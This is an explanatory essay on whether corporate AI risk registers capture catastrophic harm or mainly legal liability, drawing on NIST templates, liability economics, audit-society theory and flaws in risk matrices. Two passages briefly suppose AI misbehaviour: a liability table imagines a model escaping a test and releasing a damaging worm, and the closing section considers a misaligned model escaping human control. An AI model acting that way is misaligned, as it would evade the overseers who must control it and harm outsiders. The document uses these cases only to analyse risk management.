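# Do corporate AI risk registers track catastrophic harms or mainly legal exposure?

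## What a risk register is and how to tell what it tracks

A risk register is an organisation's list of things that could go wrong for it, usually with a score, a responsible person and a planned response for each. Banks, hospitals, government departments and software companies keep them, and many registers now include entries for artificial intelligence. A company might worry that its chatbot will reproduce copyrighted text and prompt a lawsuit, or that a model it trained will help someone build a biological weapon. Companies use registers to decide where money and attention go, so it matters whether the registers include catastrophic harms as well as legal risks.

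Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass death, of damage on a national or global scale, or of people losing control of AI systems. Some laws and company policies define it differently, often with a numerical threshold. Legal exposure means what a company could lose through lawsuits, fines, regulatory action and the cost of compliance. The two overlap, since an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands would also lead to many lawsuits. The wording of an entry still matters in practice, because a company that records the risk as liability for misuse has reason to tighten its terms of service and buy more insurance, while one that records it as deaths has reason to add safeguards to the model or decide not to release it.

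### One row, field by field

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a template for cybersecurity risk registers. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) fills in the template with invented entries. The top-ranked entry concerns ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays.

| Field | Entry |
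|---|---|
| Priority | 1 |
| Risk description | An outside attacker deploys ransomware and the financial systems become unavailable |
| Category | System and information integrity |
| Likelihood | 0.9 |
| Impact | 0.9 |
| Exposure | 80% (high) |
| Response | Mitigate: segment internal networks, improve backup plans |
| Cost of response | $3.7 million |
| Owner | Jemima Daugherty, with Carly Hickman as backup |
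| Status | Open |

The description includes both the cause (the attacker) and the consequence (no financial systems). Impact is the severity of that consequence, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Exposure is likelihood times impact, which here is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, rounded to 80% in the template. Exposure is a ranking score, not a probability, even though it is written as a percentage. It puts ransomware far above the theft of a PC from the reception area, which scores 0.75 × 0.1, or 7.5%, and which the imaginary organisation accepts. Many companies use words or coloured bands instead of numbers, in a grid called a risk matrix. Such scoring works particularly badly for events that are very rare and very large.

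Registers often carry two scores for each risk. Inherent risk is the level with no safeguards, and residual risk is the level once safeguards are in place. Quinn and colleagues mostly use a score in between, "current" risk, because nearly every organisation already has some safeguards. Suppose that better backups cut the ransomware impact from 0.9 to 0.3 but left an attack just as likely. (These numbers are made up for illustration.) The residual score would then be 0.27, and ransomware would drop from first place to second, behind the loss of a portable workstation full of digital designs, which scores 0.56. That drop depends entirely on someone's estimate of how well the backups will work.

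The template puts review dates in a linked "risk detail record" instead of a column in the register. The record shows when someone first recorded the risk, when someone last assessed it, and when the next assessment is due, along with the assumptions behind the score and the names of the people who took part. This keeps the register short, but it also means that people higher up in a company can receive a score without the reasoning behind it.

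Another row in the same example concerns a natural disaster that knocks out communications circuits and cuts off customers. The response is "transfer", meaning the organisation buys insurance for $125,000 to cover its own disruption. The register lists the risk as closed because the organisation would get its money back, even though customers would still have no service after a real disaster.

### Whose losses count

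Risk registers are part of enterprise risk management (ERM), the company-wide process of identifying, scoring and reporting risks to the company's objectives. In a large organisation, technical teams keep registers for individual systems, managers combine these into departmental registers, and a risk officer merges those into one enterprise register. Senior people then select the most important entries, perhaps ten, for a short "risk profile". An engineer's worry about a dangerous model capability therefore reaches the board only if people at each step decide to include it.

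Risk managers use the register day to day, auditors check that the process works as described, and an executive committee follows the scores. Lawyers and human resources staff may also take part. Boards see the most condensed version and set the risk appetite, which is the amount and type of risk the company will take on in pursuit of its aims.

What these people look for depends on what they mean by risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which reproduces the international vocabulary standard ISO 31073, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and a consequence as an outcome that affects objectives. On a strict reading, a disaster that affected none of the company's objectives would not be a risk. But objectives can include health, safety and the environment, and the people whose needs bear on them include anyone a decision affects. A company that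 adopts "our products kill nobody" as an objective can therefore put deaths on its register under this definition, though the definition doesn't require it to.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts the organisational standard ISO 31000 with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety engineering standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. It favours Guide 51 as the basis for advanced AI and excludes risk transfer and acceptance from mitigation, because neither reduces harm. The insurance policy in the natural-disaster row transfers risk, so it would not count as mitigation under this definition.

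NIST's sample enterprise register shows what the organisational approach tends to look like in a completed register. It scores ten risks, with separate columns for financial, reputation and mission impact. One risk is "A flaw in product quality leads to reputational damage and reduced sales", with no mention of injury to the product's users. It ranks last, with a high impact on reputation and mission but a low likelihood. A regulatory compliance failure that leads to fines, penalties and legal fees ranks fourth.

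This example is limited evidence because the entries are fictional, the guidance is about cybersecurity, and a public agency's "mission" could well include keeping people alive. But the three columns match what Quinn and colleagues describe as the common primary purpose of ERM, which is to protect mission, finances and reputation. They also note that organisations often translate dissimilar risks into money to compare them.

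### How AI got onto the list

Much of the structure for AI entries comes from two documents from 2023. One is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Its central part, *AI RMF Core* (2023), sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", an organisation describes a system's impacts on individuals, groups, communities, organisations and society, and documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. These correspond to the likelihood and impact columns of a register, and they explicitly cover impacts on outsiders. Elsewhere, the framework also includes possible harm to the environment and the planet.

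The framework lists legal risks separately, including the risk of infringing someone else's intellectual property. A company can address those and do little about risks to society at large, because NIST lets users choose the parts they want and states that the actions are not a checklist. NIST is now revising the framework.

ISO/IEC 42001, the other document, is an international standard for AI management systems. It covers how an organisation runs its AI processes as a whole, including risk management. Ziosi and colleagues point out that it and ISO/IEC 23894, its companion on AI risk, mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single task. Both standards were largely written before general-purpose models arrived. A company could follow both carefully and still get little help in deciding whether to register a model that writes code, answers chemistry questions and carries out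 tasks online as one risk or many.

### Three documents that are easy to confuse

Companies publish very little of their internal risk registers. Quinn and colleagues describe boards balancing the duty to inform regulators and other stakeholders against the need to keep sensitive information from competitors and attackers. A candid list of weaknesses is among the most sensitive documents a company has, and outsiders mostly see one when a court or an accident inquiry forces the company to disclose it. Two other kinds of document are public, and people sometimes treat them as the register.

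Risk factors are the warnings to investors that US-listed companies must include in their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They appear in the annual report, Form 10-K, with updates in the quarterly Form 10-Q. In the process Quinn and colleagues describe, a company breaks a broad statement in a filing, such as one about information security, into narrower statements and finally into individual register entries. The company also uses its enterprise risk profile to inform its disclosures. But risk factors are written for investors, who want to know what could hurt the company or its shares, so they cover harm to anyone else in terms of what it would cost the company.

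Frontier safety frameworks are policies that a small group of AI developers have published for assessing and limiting severe risks from the most capable models. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk standards. The standards prescribe a process for finding risks, while the frameworks mostly start from a predetermined list that includes cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The frameworks then set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. They seldom connect those thresholds to a stated likelihood or severity, so a reader usually can't convert a threshold into a row in a risk register. Some developers also issue periodic risk reports, in which they argue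 how large the catastrophic risk from their current models is.

Both kinds of public document are indirect evidence of what a register contains, and they are biased in opposite directions. Filings focus on financial risk because they are written for investors, so a filing that omits catastrophe does not show that the company's register omits it too. Frameworks focus on catastrophe because that is their subject, and a company can publish a serious one while its board reviews a list of top ten risks made up of lawsuits, outages and lost customers. Evidence that goes against these biases is more informative, such as a filing that warns investors of mass harm or a framework whose commitments weaken when a competitor gets ahead. Not every organisation publishes these documents. A hospital or an insurer that only uses AI will normally have no frontier framework, and if it is not listed on a stock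 exchange, it may have no risk factors either.

### Five tests

A company can mention catastrophe in its risk register without doing anything about it, so looking for the word is not enough. Five questions are a better test, and they also apply to filings and frameworks.

1. Is the catastrophe listed? Adding a line costs almost nothing, so a yes is weak evidence. A no is strong evidence, at least where the register is complete. A row that just reads "AI safety" could mean anything from an offensive chatbot reply to a pandemic, and shouldn't count until someone spells out the event.

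2. Does the score count losses to outsiders? AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary, observes that most risk management techniques evolved to protect a particular person or company. If a terrorist uses an AI system to make a bioweapon, society at large bears the harm and the developer does not. A register with columns only for finance, reputation and mission can record that event, but it will score the lawsuits and the headlines.

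3. Does the severity scale reach that far? One established method, risk-bearing capacity, sets the limit at what the organisation can take without endangering its own stability. If the top band of a scale means "threatens the survival of the company", a hundred deaths and a hundred million deaths may land in the same band. Safety-critical industries anchor their limits outside the firm. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

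4. Does someone have authority to act on the entry? The vocabulary standard that the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces defines a risk owner as a person or entity with "accountability and authority" to manage the risk. NIST's template makes the owner "responsible and accountable" and leaves authority out. The difference is real for a dangerous model, where the effective measure may be to delay a launch and the owner may be a safety manager who cannot order one. Even having an owner is not a given: in April 2025 AI Frontiers noted that developers did not as a rule assign one to each area of AI risk, as financial institutions do for theirs.

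5. Has an entry ever changed a decision? Registers exist to do this. In the ERM process that Quinn and colleagues describe, leaders weigh the risks and then continue, speed up, scale back, delay or cancel major projects, and NIST expects the mapping of an AI system's impacts to inform an early choice about whether to build or deploy it at all. The evidence to look for is a launch that slipped, a product that lost a feature, or a budget that moved because of what was in the row. It is the hardest of the five to check from outside, because a company that cancels a project seldom explains why, and one that goes ahead can always say that it considered the risk.

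## Why theory predicts a drift towards legal protection

A company that scores risks only by what it would lose itself can rank a catastrophe below a lawsuit, even if it scores every risk honestly. It cannot lose more than it owns, so its scores leave out any harm beyond that amount. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses how this affects safety when a party is "judgment proof", meaning that it cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

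### Harm that a company could never pay for

In an example with invented numbers, an AI developer is worth $50 billion. Its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The developer also faces a 20% chance each year of losing a copyright case that would cost it $2 billion.

| Risk | Yearly chance | Most the developer can lose | Developer's expected loss per year | Expected harm to everyone per year |
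|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $50 billion | $50 million at most | $10 billion |
| Copyright case | 20% | $2 billion | $400 million | $400 million at most |

The lawsuit ranks first because its expected cost to the developer is eight times that of the catastrophe. If risks were ranked by harm to everyone, the catastrophe would come first, with at least 25 times the expected harm of the lawsuit. Making the catastrophe ten times worse wouldn't move it up the developer's list, because the developer would already lose everything in the original one. It would move up only if it became more likely, and its probability would have to reach 1 in 125 a year to match the lawsuit.

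The ranking depends on how much the company is worth. With the same numbers, a developer worth more than $400 billion would rank the catastrophe first. A developer worth $2 trillion would have an expected loss of $2 billion a year, but that is only a fifth of the expected harm, so a very rich developer could rank the risks correctly and still spend far too little on prevention.

In Shavell's model, x is the cost of the care a company takes, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, L is the harm an accident causes and y is the company's assets. Society does best when the company minimises x + p(x)L. But if y is smaller than L, a company that must pay for any accident it causes and considers only expected money will minimise x + p(x)y. Extra care then saves the company less than it saves society, so the company takes too little care, or none if its assets are small enough.

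Companies also take on activities that they would avoid if they had to pay in full for the harm. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The equivalent for an AI developer is training or releasing a dangerous model.

The formulas above assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell finds the problem milder under negligence, because a careful company escapes liability entirely. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of the catastrophe, and a court would accept it as reasonable care. The safeguard would save the $50 billion developer $25 million a year under strict liability and $50 million under negligence, so at a price of $40 million the developer would buy it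 only under negligence. Negligence doesn't always have this advantage, because Shavell modelled care as effort that doesn't reduce the money available for damages. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, finds more care under strict liability when care costs money. At a price of $60 million, this developer would refuse the safeguard under both rules, although it would prevent an expected $5 billion of harm a year.

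A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy liability insurance. If Shavell's person with $30,000 in assets insured against the full $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium would cover losses that person would never have had to pay. The AI developer would pay $10 billion a year for full cover at a fair price, a fifth of the company's value, to remove its own expected loss of $50 million. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such rules can improve decisions about whether to engage in a harmful activity but may shut out parties with few assets. Compulsory cover also tends to weaken the motive for care when insurers can't see how careful the customer is, as could easily happen with an AI developer's internal testing. Shavell's other remedies include safety regulation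 and criminal penalties, and the threat of prison applies to managers even when their company has nothing left to pay.

### Managing the blame

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, studied how organisations document risk, which the economic argument doesn't depend on. *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) starts with his own field. The primary risk in an audit is that a company's accounts are materially wrong. Auditors had also come to worry about a secondary risk, that they would lose money or reputation over a bad audit. Power argues that the same shift was under way in professions, insurers and governments.

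In Power's account, customers, the press and politicians become quicker to blame organisations for failures, and organisations respond with internal controls that record who was responsible for what. Employees then risk being seen not to have followed the system, so they spend time protecting themselves and give less attention to the original risk. He thinks no organisation can easily stop on its own, because everyone involved is behaving sensibly. In one of his examples, university staff write blander student references to protect themselves, so employers learn less from them and hire consultants to run checks.

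In AI, the primary risk might be that a model helps someone build a weapon, and the secondary risk that people blame the company for releasing it. A signed and dated test report helps the company defend itself against that blame, even if the test was bad at detecting the danger.

The two kinds of risk can even favour opposite choices. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, an oil installation, at sea. Shell calculated that this option would do the least environmental harm, but campaigners organised boycotts of its petrol stations and Shell lost money. Power concedes that for a company whose main asset is its name, one could call reputation the primary risk. That is fair from the shareholders' point of view, but it doesn't protect anyone else the company might injure.

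Power applied this argument to risk registers in a 2016 essay, *Artefacts of risk management*, in the magazine Risk & Regulation. Some documents, such as a pilot's checklist, are for the person who has to act on them, while others exist mainly so that managers, regulators or investigators can judge performance afterwards. People use registers both to manage a risk and to show that they managed it. Power writes that many studies suggest people put as much effort into keeping defensible records as into managing the risk, and that this may raise the overall danger.

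He had already applied the idea to enterprise risk management (ERM) in *The risk management of nothing* (2009), written after the financial crisis. There he argues that ERM follows a "logic of the audit trail" and copes badly with connections that cross an organisation's boundary. The 2016 essay describes this problem in banking, where before the crisis bankers and regulators mostly measured whether each bank was sound and gave much less attention to how banks depended on one another. An AI developer's register could have the same gap for dangers that no single developer creates, such as a race to release models before anyone has tested them properly.

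Discomfort may also keep catastrophes off a risk register. *The illusion of enterprise risk management*, a review of the 2009 paper on the blog Eight to Late, quotes Power's description of compliance work as a "cognitively comfortable world". Filling in forms reassures people in a way that imagining how their company might cause a disaster doesn't, so they avoid imagining it even without a lawyer's advice.

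Power's later paper, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), tries to explain why record-keeping spreads despite so many complaints about it. Its explanation is that people who produce records every day come to treat them as the facts and carry the method into new areas. But Power argues that the process isn't inherently harmful, because it can also give a value a visible place in an organisation. For example, a row headed "mass casualties", with an owner and a review date, might be the only thing that gets a board to discuss the subject.

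He also doubts that liability law is the main cause of defensive reporting, and in 2004 he expected legal reform to reduce it only slightly. If he is right, registers drift towards protection from blame in general, not just from lawsuits.

### Courts that accept the paperwork

Judges could counteract this by checking whether a company's procedures work. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that judges often don't check. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) sets out her theory for American employment law. Civil rights statutes forbid discrimination but are vague about what an employer must do. Employers respond with visible structures that none of the statutes explicitly requires, such as anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and compliance offices. These structures spread until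 they look normal, and lawyers tell clients that having them gives protection. Judges, most of whom have held leadership roles in organisations and represented large ones as lawyers, then start to read the structures as signs of fair treatment.

The three authors tested the last step on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students marked each case in which a judge used a policy or procedure as evidence of non-discrimination without properly examining whether it was adequate. Employers were much more likely to win outright in those cases. In one ruling the article describes, the company's policy told an employee to report harassment to her supervisor, the person she was accusing. The court acknowledged the problem but found for the company, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

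*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found with the same sample that such deference grew over time. It was most likely when plaintiffs lacked clout and when judges had to rule on things they could not observe. A future case about whether an AI developer took enough care might well meet both conditions. However, some judges may have reached their decision on other grounds and cited the policy afterwards to justify it in their written opinions, which would produce the same correlation even if the policy had not influenced any decision.

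In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec describes how a company that profits from breaking the rules could adopt a compliance programme for show and keep breaking them. Many areas of American law reduce or remove a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. Courts find it hard to judge whether a programme works, especially after the event, while the outward signs of an effective one are easy to copy. Honest companies have to adopt these signs too, because courts treat companies without them harshly.

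Krawiec found only three large studies that tested the programmes recommended in the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, and none found that they deterred lawbreaking. One, on workplace safety, found more wilful and repeated violations at companies with more of the recommended structures. The researchers suspected that the programmes were for show, though a company with a bad record also has more reason to build one. Krawiec calls the evidence sparse and mixed, and thinks that most managers probably want to prevent violations.

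Some structures do work. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which agreements that held employers accountable for goals and timetables increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training did little. By analogy, an AI register is more likely to change behaviour if it sets a measurable limit and someone must answer for breaching it than if it merely refers to a policy.

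### When writing a danger down costs money

Records can protect a company, but they can also help people who sue it, so companies have a reason not to write everything down. To win a negligence case, an injured person generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and an internal document that describes the danger shows that the company did foresee it. If the company went ahead anyway, a jury may treat the document as evidence that it decided to let people get hurt.

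*Corporate Risk Analysis*, by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, opens with a 1999 case in which a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over severe burns to passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had analysed the fire risks and the cost of design changes. Companies don't always end up paying what a jury awards. Viscusi gave almost 500 jury-eligible people a car accident scenario and varied whether the company had done a risk analysis, and of what kind. Even a sound analysis didn't make punitive damages less likely. A company that had put a higher money value on a life got a larger penalty, apparently because jurors used the number as a starting point. Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* also reports an experiment in which mock jurors punished companies for weighing risk against cost, though the size of the award depended on how the economic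 analysis came across at trial.

Risk registers are prone to this problem. NIST's template puts a risk's score and the cost of the response in the same row. A row stating that a safeguard costs $60 million and that the company accepted the risk would be very useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. Buying the safeguard is the safest response, but leaving the row out or wording it vaguely costs less. Court records and accident inquiries show how some companies have chosen.

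Staying silent about a danger protects an AI developer less than it might protect a maker of car parts, because the dangers of AI are public knowledge. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that experts warn of serious misuse and many AI companies acknowledge the possibility, which makes misuse easier to call foreseeable. A developer therefore gains little by leaving "biological weapons" off its register. But the developer may be the only one who knows how a particular model did on a particular test. A developer that feared its own documents would be used against it in court would thus have reason to mention catastrophe in general terms and stay vague about its own models.

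### Where liability and safety coincide

Van der Merwe and colleagues emphasise a good counterargument. American tort law, the law of civil claims for injury, requires everyone to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. This duty extends to anyone foreseeably at risk, including people with no contract with the company. A register that covered only legal exposure would therefore still have to include many injuries to outsiders.

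Precautions make an accident less likely, and they make a court less likely to find the developer negligent if one happens. Good records help in court because they let a developer prove that it tested its model and acted on the results. Courts also treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, so once most developers adopt a safeguard, the rest run a legal risk by skipping it. This can push companies to do more than regulations require.

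It is less clear how much this improves safety in practice. In *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, Viscusi compared US states with and without punitive damages on measures including accident rates, chemical spills and medical malpractice injuries, and found no significant deterrent effect. This is evidence against punitive damages as a deterrent, but only weak evidence about ordinary damages. The comparison may also miss some deterrence, because a company that sells nationwide has to consider the strictest states wherever it is based.

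Liability works best as a stand-in for safety when a harm is foreseeable, when victims can trace it to the company, and when the company can pay for it. Applying these conditions to some possible AI harms gives a rough picture:

| Harm | Foreseeable? | Traceable? | Payable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes a test and its computer worm does $50 million of damage | Probably | Often, if investigators find the source | Yes, for a large developer |
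| Criminals use a model to steal one person's bank login | Yes | Rarely, as the victim may never learn that AI was involved | Yes |
| A model floods an election with false stories | Yes | Hard to link to any one person's loss | Unclear, as there is no injury or property damage to price |
| A model helps someone start a pandemic | Probably, given public warnings | Perhaps, if the evidence survives | No |

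The worm belongs high on a register however the company scores it. The company couldn't pay for all the harm from the pandemic, and van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair. Some courts have refused to hold gun manufacturers liable for foreseeable misuse of their products, and courts could treat AI developers the same way. In the worst cases of lost control over AI, there might be no working court to hear a claim.

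The gap is smaller than the table suggests when the same safeguard protects against both small and large harms. A developer that secures its test environment to avoid liability for a worm that does $50 million in damage also gets some protection against a far worse one. But legal exposure gives a company little reason to take precautions that matter only in the extreme case, such as holding back a profitable model because of a small chance that it could help someone cause a pandemic.

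### One lopsided register, several explanations

These theories describe pressures that a company can resist. Shavell's model assumes that a company considers only its own wealth, but real executives may be unwilling to risk killing people and would have to live through the catastrophe themselves. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024) discusses criticisms that Power's original work concentrated on Britain, tended to pick cases that fitted its argument, and lacked a mechanism. Power meant the audit-trail model to supply that mechanism. Edelman's evidence comes from employment disputes. As of May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose AI, so nobody could yet say whether judges would defer to an AI company's safety paperwork as they had deferred to harassment policies.

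The theories also disagree about what is going wrong. If Shavell's limit on assets is the main problem, catastrophes score low because liability is too weak, and richer companies should give them more weight. If fear of incriminating documents is the main problem, liability has too much influence on what people write, and engineers will know of dangers that the register leaves out. On Power's account, the register might well contain a complete entry for the catastrophe, but the entry would change nothing. A register whose top ten risks were all lawsuits and fines would fit either of the first two explanations, and nobody could tell which was right without knowing what the engineers knew when the company wrote it.

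## Whether a scored list can represent a rare catastrophe

A company that counted all the harm it might do to outsiders, and was not afraid to put it in writing, could still rank a catastrophe near the bottom of its risk register because of the arithmetic in the risk matrix that many companies use to rank entries.

### How a matrix produces a score

To build a matrix, a company divides likelihood and severity into bands, usually three to five of each, and numbers them. Someone then picks a likelihood band and a severity band for each risk and multiplies the two numbers, so scores on a five-by-five grid run from 1 to 25. The bands below are invented for illustration.

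| Band | Chance per year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $100,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 5% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | 5% to 20% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 4 | 20% to 50% | $10 million to $100 million |
| 5 | Over 50% | Over $100 million |

Suppose the company enters four risks and counts everyone's losses, not just its own.

| Risk | Chance per year | Loss | Score | Expected loss per year |
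|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | 30% | $150 million | 4 × 5 = 20 | $45 million |
| Customer data leak | 10% | $500,000 | 3 × 2 = 6 | $50,000 |
| AI catastrophe | 0.1% | $10 trillion | 1 × 5 = 5 | $10 billion |
| Billing errors | 60% | $50,000 | 5 × 1 = 5 | $30,000 |

The catastrophe's expected loss is about 220 times the lawsuit's, but its score is only a quarter as high. It gets the same score as the billing errors, whose expected loss is over 300,000 times smaller. One reason is that losses of $150 million and $10 trillion both fall in the top severity band, which counts as 5. Another is that no risk in the lowest likelihood band can score above 5, however large the loss.

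The oil industry has used matrices with the same defect. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in the petroleum magazine JPT of a 2014 paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, describes a matrix whose top severity band starts at $20 million. A $20 million loss therefore gets the same severity score as a $50 billion loss, roughly what the Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico cost BP.

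At least one AI developer multiplies scores too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, with hazards that are harder to detect scoring higher. The maximum of 64 suggests three four-point scales. If so, a permanent, undetectable disaster in the lowest likelihood band gets at most 16 points, the same as a severe, very likely hazard that is easy to detect.

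### What Cox proved

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed these grids mathematically and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One cause, which Cox calls "range compression", is that very different risks get identical ratings, as the lawsuit and the catastrophe do on severity. He also found that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings, because choosing a band takes judgement.

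Another of Cox's results concerns how companies colour the cells, usually green for acceptable, yellow for "monitor, and reduce if possible" and red for "must fix". Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's proof, which starts from three modest requirements. Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green cell. A small rise in likelihood and severity shouldn't move a risk straight from green to red. Risks of equal size should have the same colour, at least at the red and green ends. Together, these requirements mean that every cell in the lowest likelihood row must be green, however severe the consequences, and that no cell in the row above it can be red.

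This happens because the lowest row includes likelihoods down to zero. Even at the highest severity, some risks in that row are as small as those in the harmless corner of the grid, so the cell can't be red. Cox's severity scale has a maximum, but a band such as "over $100 million" has none, so the cell that holds the catastrophe includes both trivial and enormous risks, and no single colour suits them all. A company can paint it red anyway and accept the inconsistency. Many matrices are already inconsistent. Most of the 30 petroleum papers that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined had inconsistent colouring, such as red cells that were less risky than some yellow ones.

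Cox shows that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse events are rarer. An example is a two-by-two grid on which both scales run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and every risk's likelihood equals 0.75 minus its severity. A risk with severity 0.6 has likelihood 0.15. It is rated medium because one of its two scores is high, but its true size is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A risk with severity 0.4 has likelihood 0.35 and is rated low, but its true size is 0.14. Every medium risk on this grid is smaller than every low one, so a coin toss would rank such pairs more accurately.

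Companies should expect the frequency and severity of accidents to be negatively correlated, because they work hardest to make their worst accidents rare. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested how much this matters, using Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The correlation was −0.81. The matrix compressed the range of risks severely, placing risks that differed a thousandfold in the same "low" category. But it put the real infections in the right categories relative to each other, and the order was wrong only after the researchers added hypothetical cases from a curve fitted to the data. They conclude that Cox's concern is valid but had limited practical scope here. Their matrix used logarithmic bands, which most likely helped.

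Some rankings depend on choices unrelated to risk. Five of the 30 petroleum papers numbered their bands in reverse, with 1 as the worst. On the grid above, reverse numbering would give the data leak 3 × 4 = 12 and the catastrophe 5 × 1 = 5. Because lower scores are now worse, the catastrophe would rank above the leak, even though the estimates of likelihood and severity are the same. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also found that small changes to the limits of the bands could reorder the list. They looked for published studies showing that matrices improve decisions about risk and found none.

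### How people read the grid and fill it in

Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised online experiments with members of the British public. In the first, 1,426 people saw made-up flood risks in a matrix or a short paragraph, then answered 18 questions comparing the risks. People shown a standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers and those shown the text averaged 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant.

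In the second experiment, with 1,273 people, each band represented a level five times that of the one before, and all participants were told this. Some saw the bands labelled 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The second group averaged 10.4 correct answers, compared with 7.6 for the first, a large effect by the usual conventions (f = 0.41). Part of the gain came from questions whose answers people could read off the new labels, but most of it remained when the researchers dropped those questions. So with ordinary labels, people can miss the size of the steps even when they have just read about it. Few of the participants had used matrices before, so the experiments are weaker evidence about professional risk managers.

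Colours can mislead as well. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Cambridge group that ran these experiments, reports that people preferred to fix risks that would move from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to do this. In the example above, halving the chance of the lawsuit would cut its score from 20 to 15 and save an expected $22.5 million a year. Halving the chance of the catastrophe would save an expected $5 billion a year without changing its score or colour.

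There is less evidence on how people fill in risk matrices. *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases* (Smith, 2009) found in industry data that people cluster their likelihood ratings towards the middle of the scale and inflate their severity ratings. The clustering could make a rare catastrophe stand out more by lifting its likelihood rating out of the lowest band. The inflated severity would make it stand out less, because lesser risks would move closer to the maximum rating, which the catastrophe already has.

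Scoring can also exaggerate the risk of a rare catastrophe. *Pitfalls of Using the Wrong Risk Matrix in PHA and LOPA*, a chemical engineering paper on two methods of analysing hazards in industrial plants, describes corporate matrices that ranked severe, unlikely accidents too high and led to demands for safeguards that may not have been warranted. But these engineers were studying a plant and looking specifically for severe accidents. A company-wide register ranks the same accident against lawsuits and outages.

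### Why misalignment doesn't fit in a row

A misaligned AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. A developer could enter "a misaligned model escapes human control" in the register and choose the top severity band without much argument. The likelihood is far harder to fill in, because this has never happened on a catastrophic scale, so there is no past frequency to estimate from.

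*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how much harm would occur without language models, mostly from historical frequencies, and then how much the models add. Many other risks have such a baseline, but loss of control does not. To check the method, the researchers secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This was only one person, in a field with a long record of incidents. An expert on AI takeover would have no such record to help them notice a wrong number.

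Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can usually specify in advance how a system might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, find that this isn't true of the most advanced AI, which has general abilities and works in open-ended settings. People disagree about how a catastrophe would unfold as well as about the numbers. Someone who has to choose a likelihood band anyway may well choose the lowest because nothing like it has happened, and readers of the register then can't tell "we don't know" from "very unlikely".

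A rare catastrophe may be left off the register before anyone scores it. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a guide to managing the risks of AI agents, suggests that organisations keep only those risks that academic research or industry case studies support. This is a sensible way to remove fanciful entries, and misalignment can stay on the register if laboratory research counts as support. But a company that insisted on case studies could not list misalignment until it had caused an accident.

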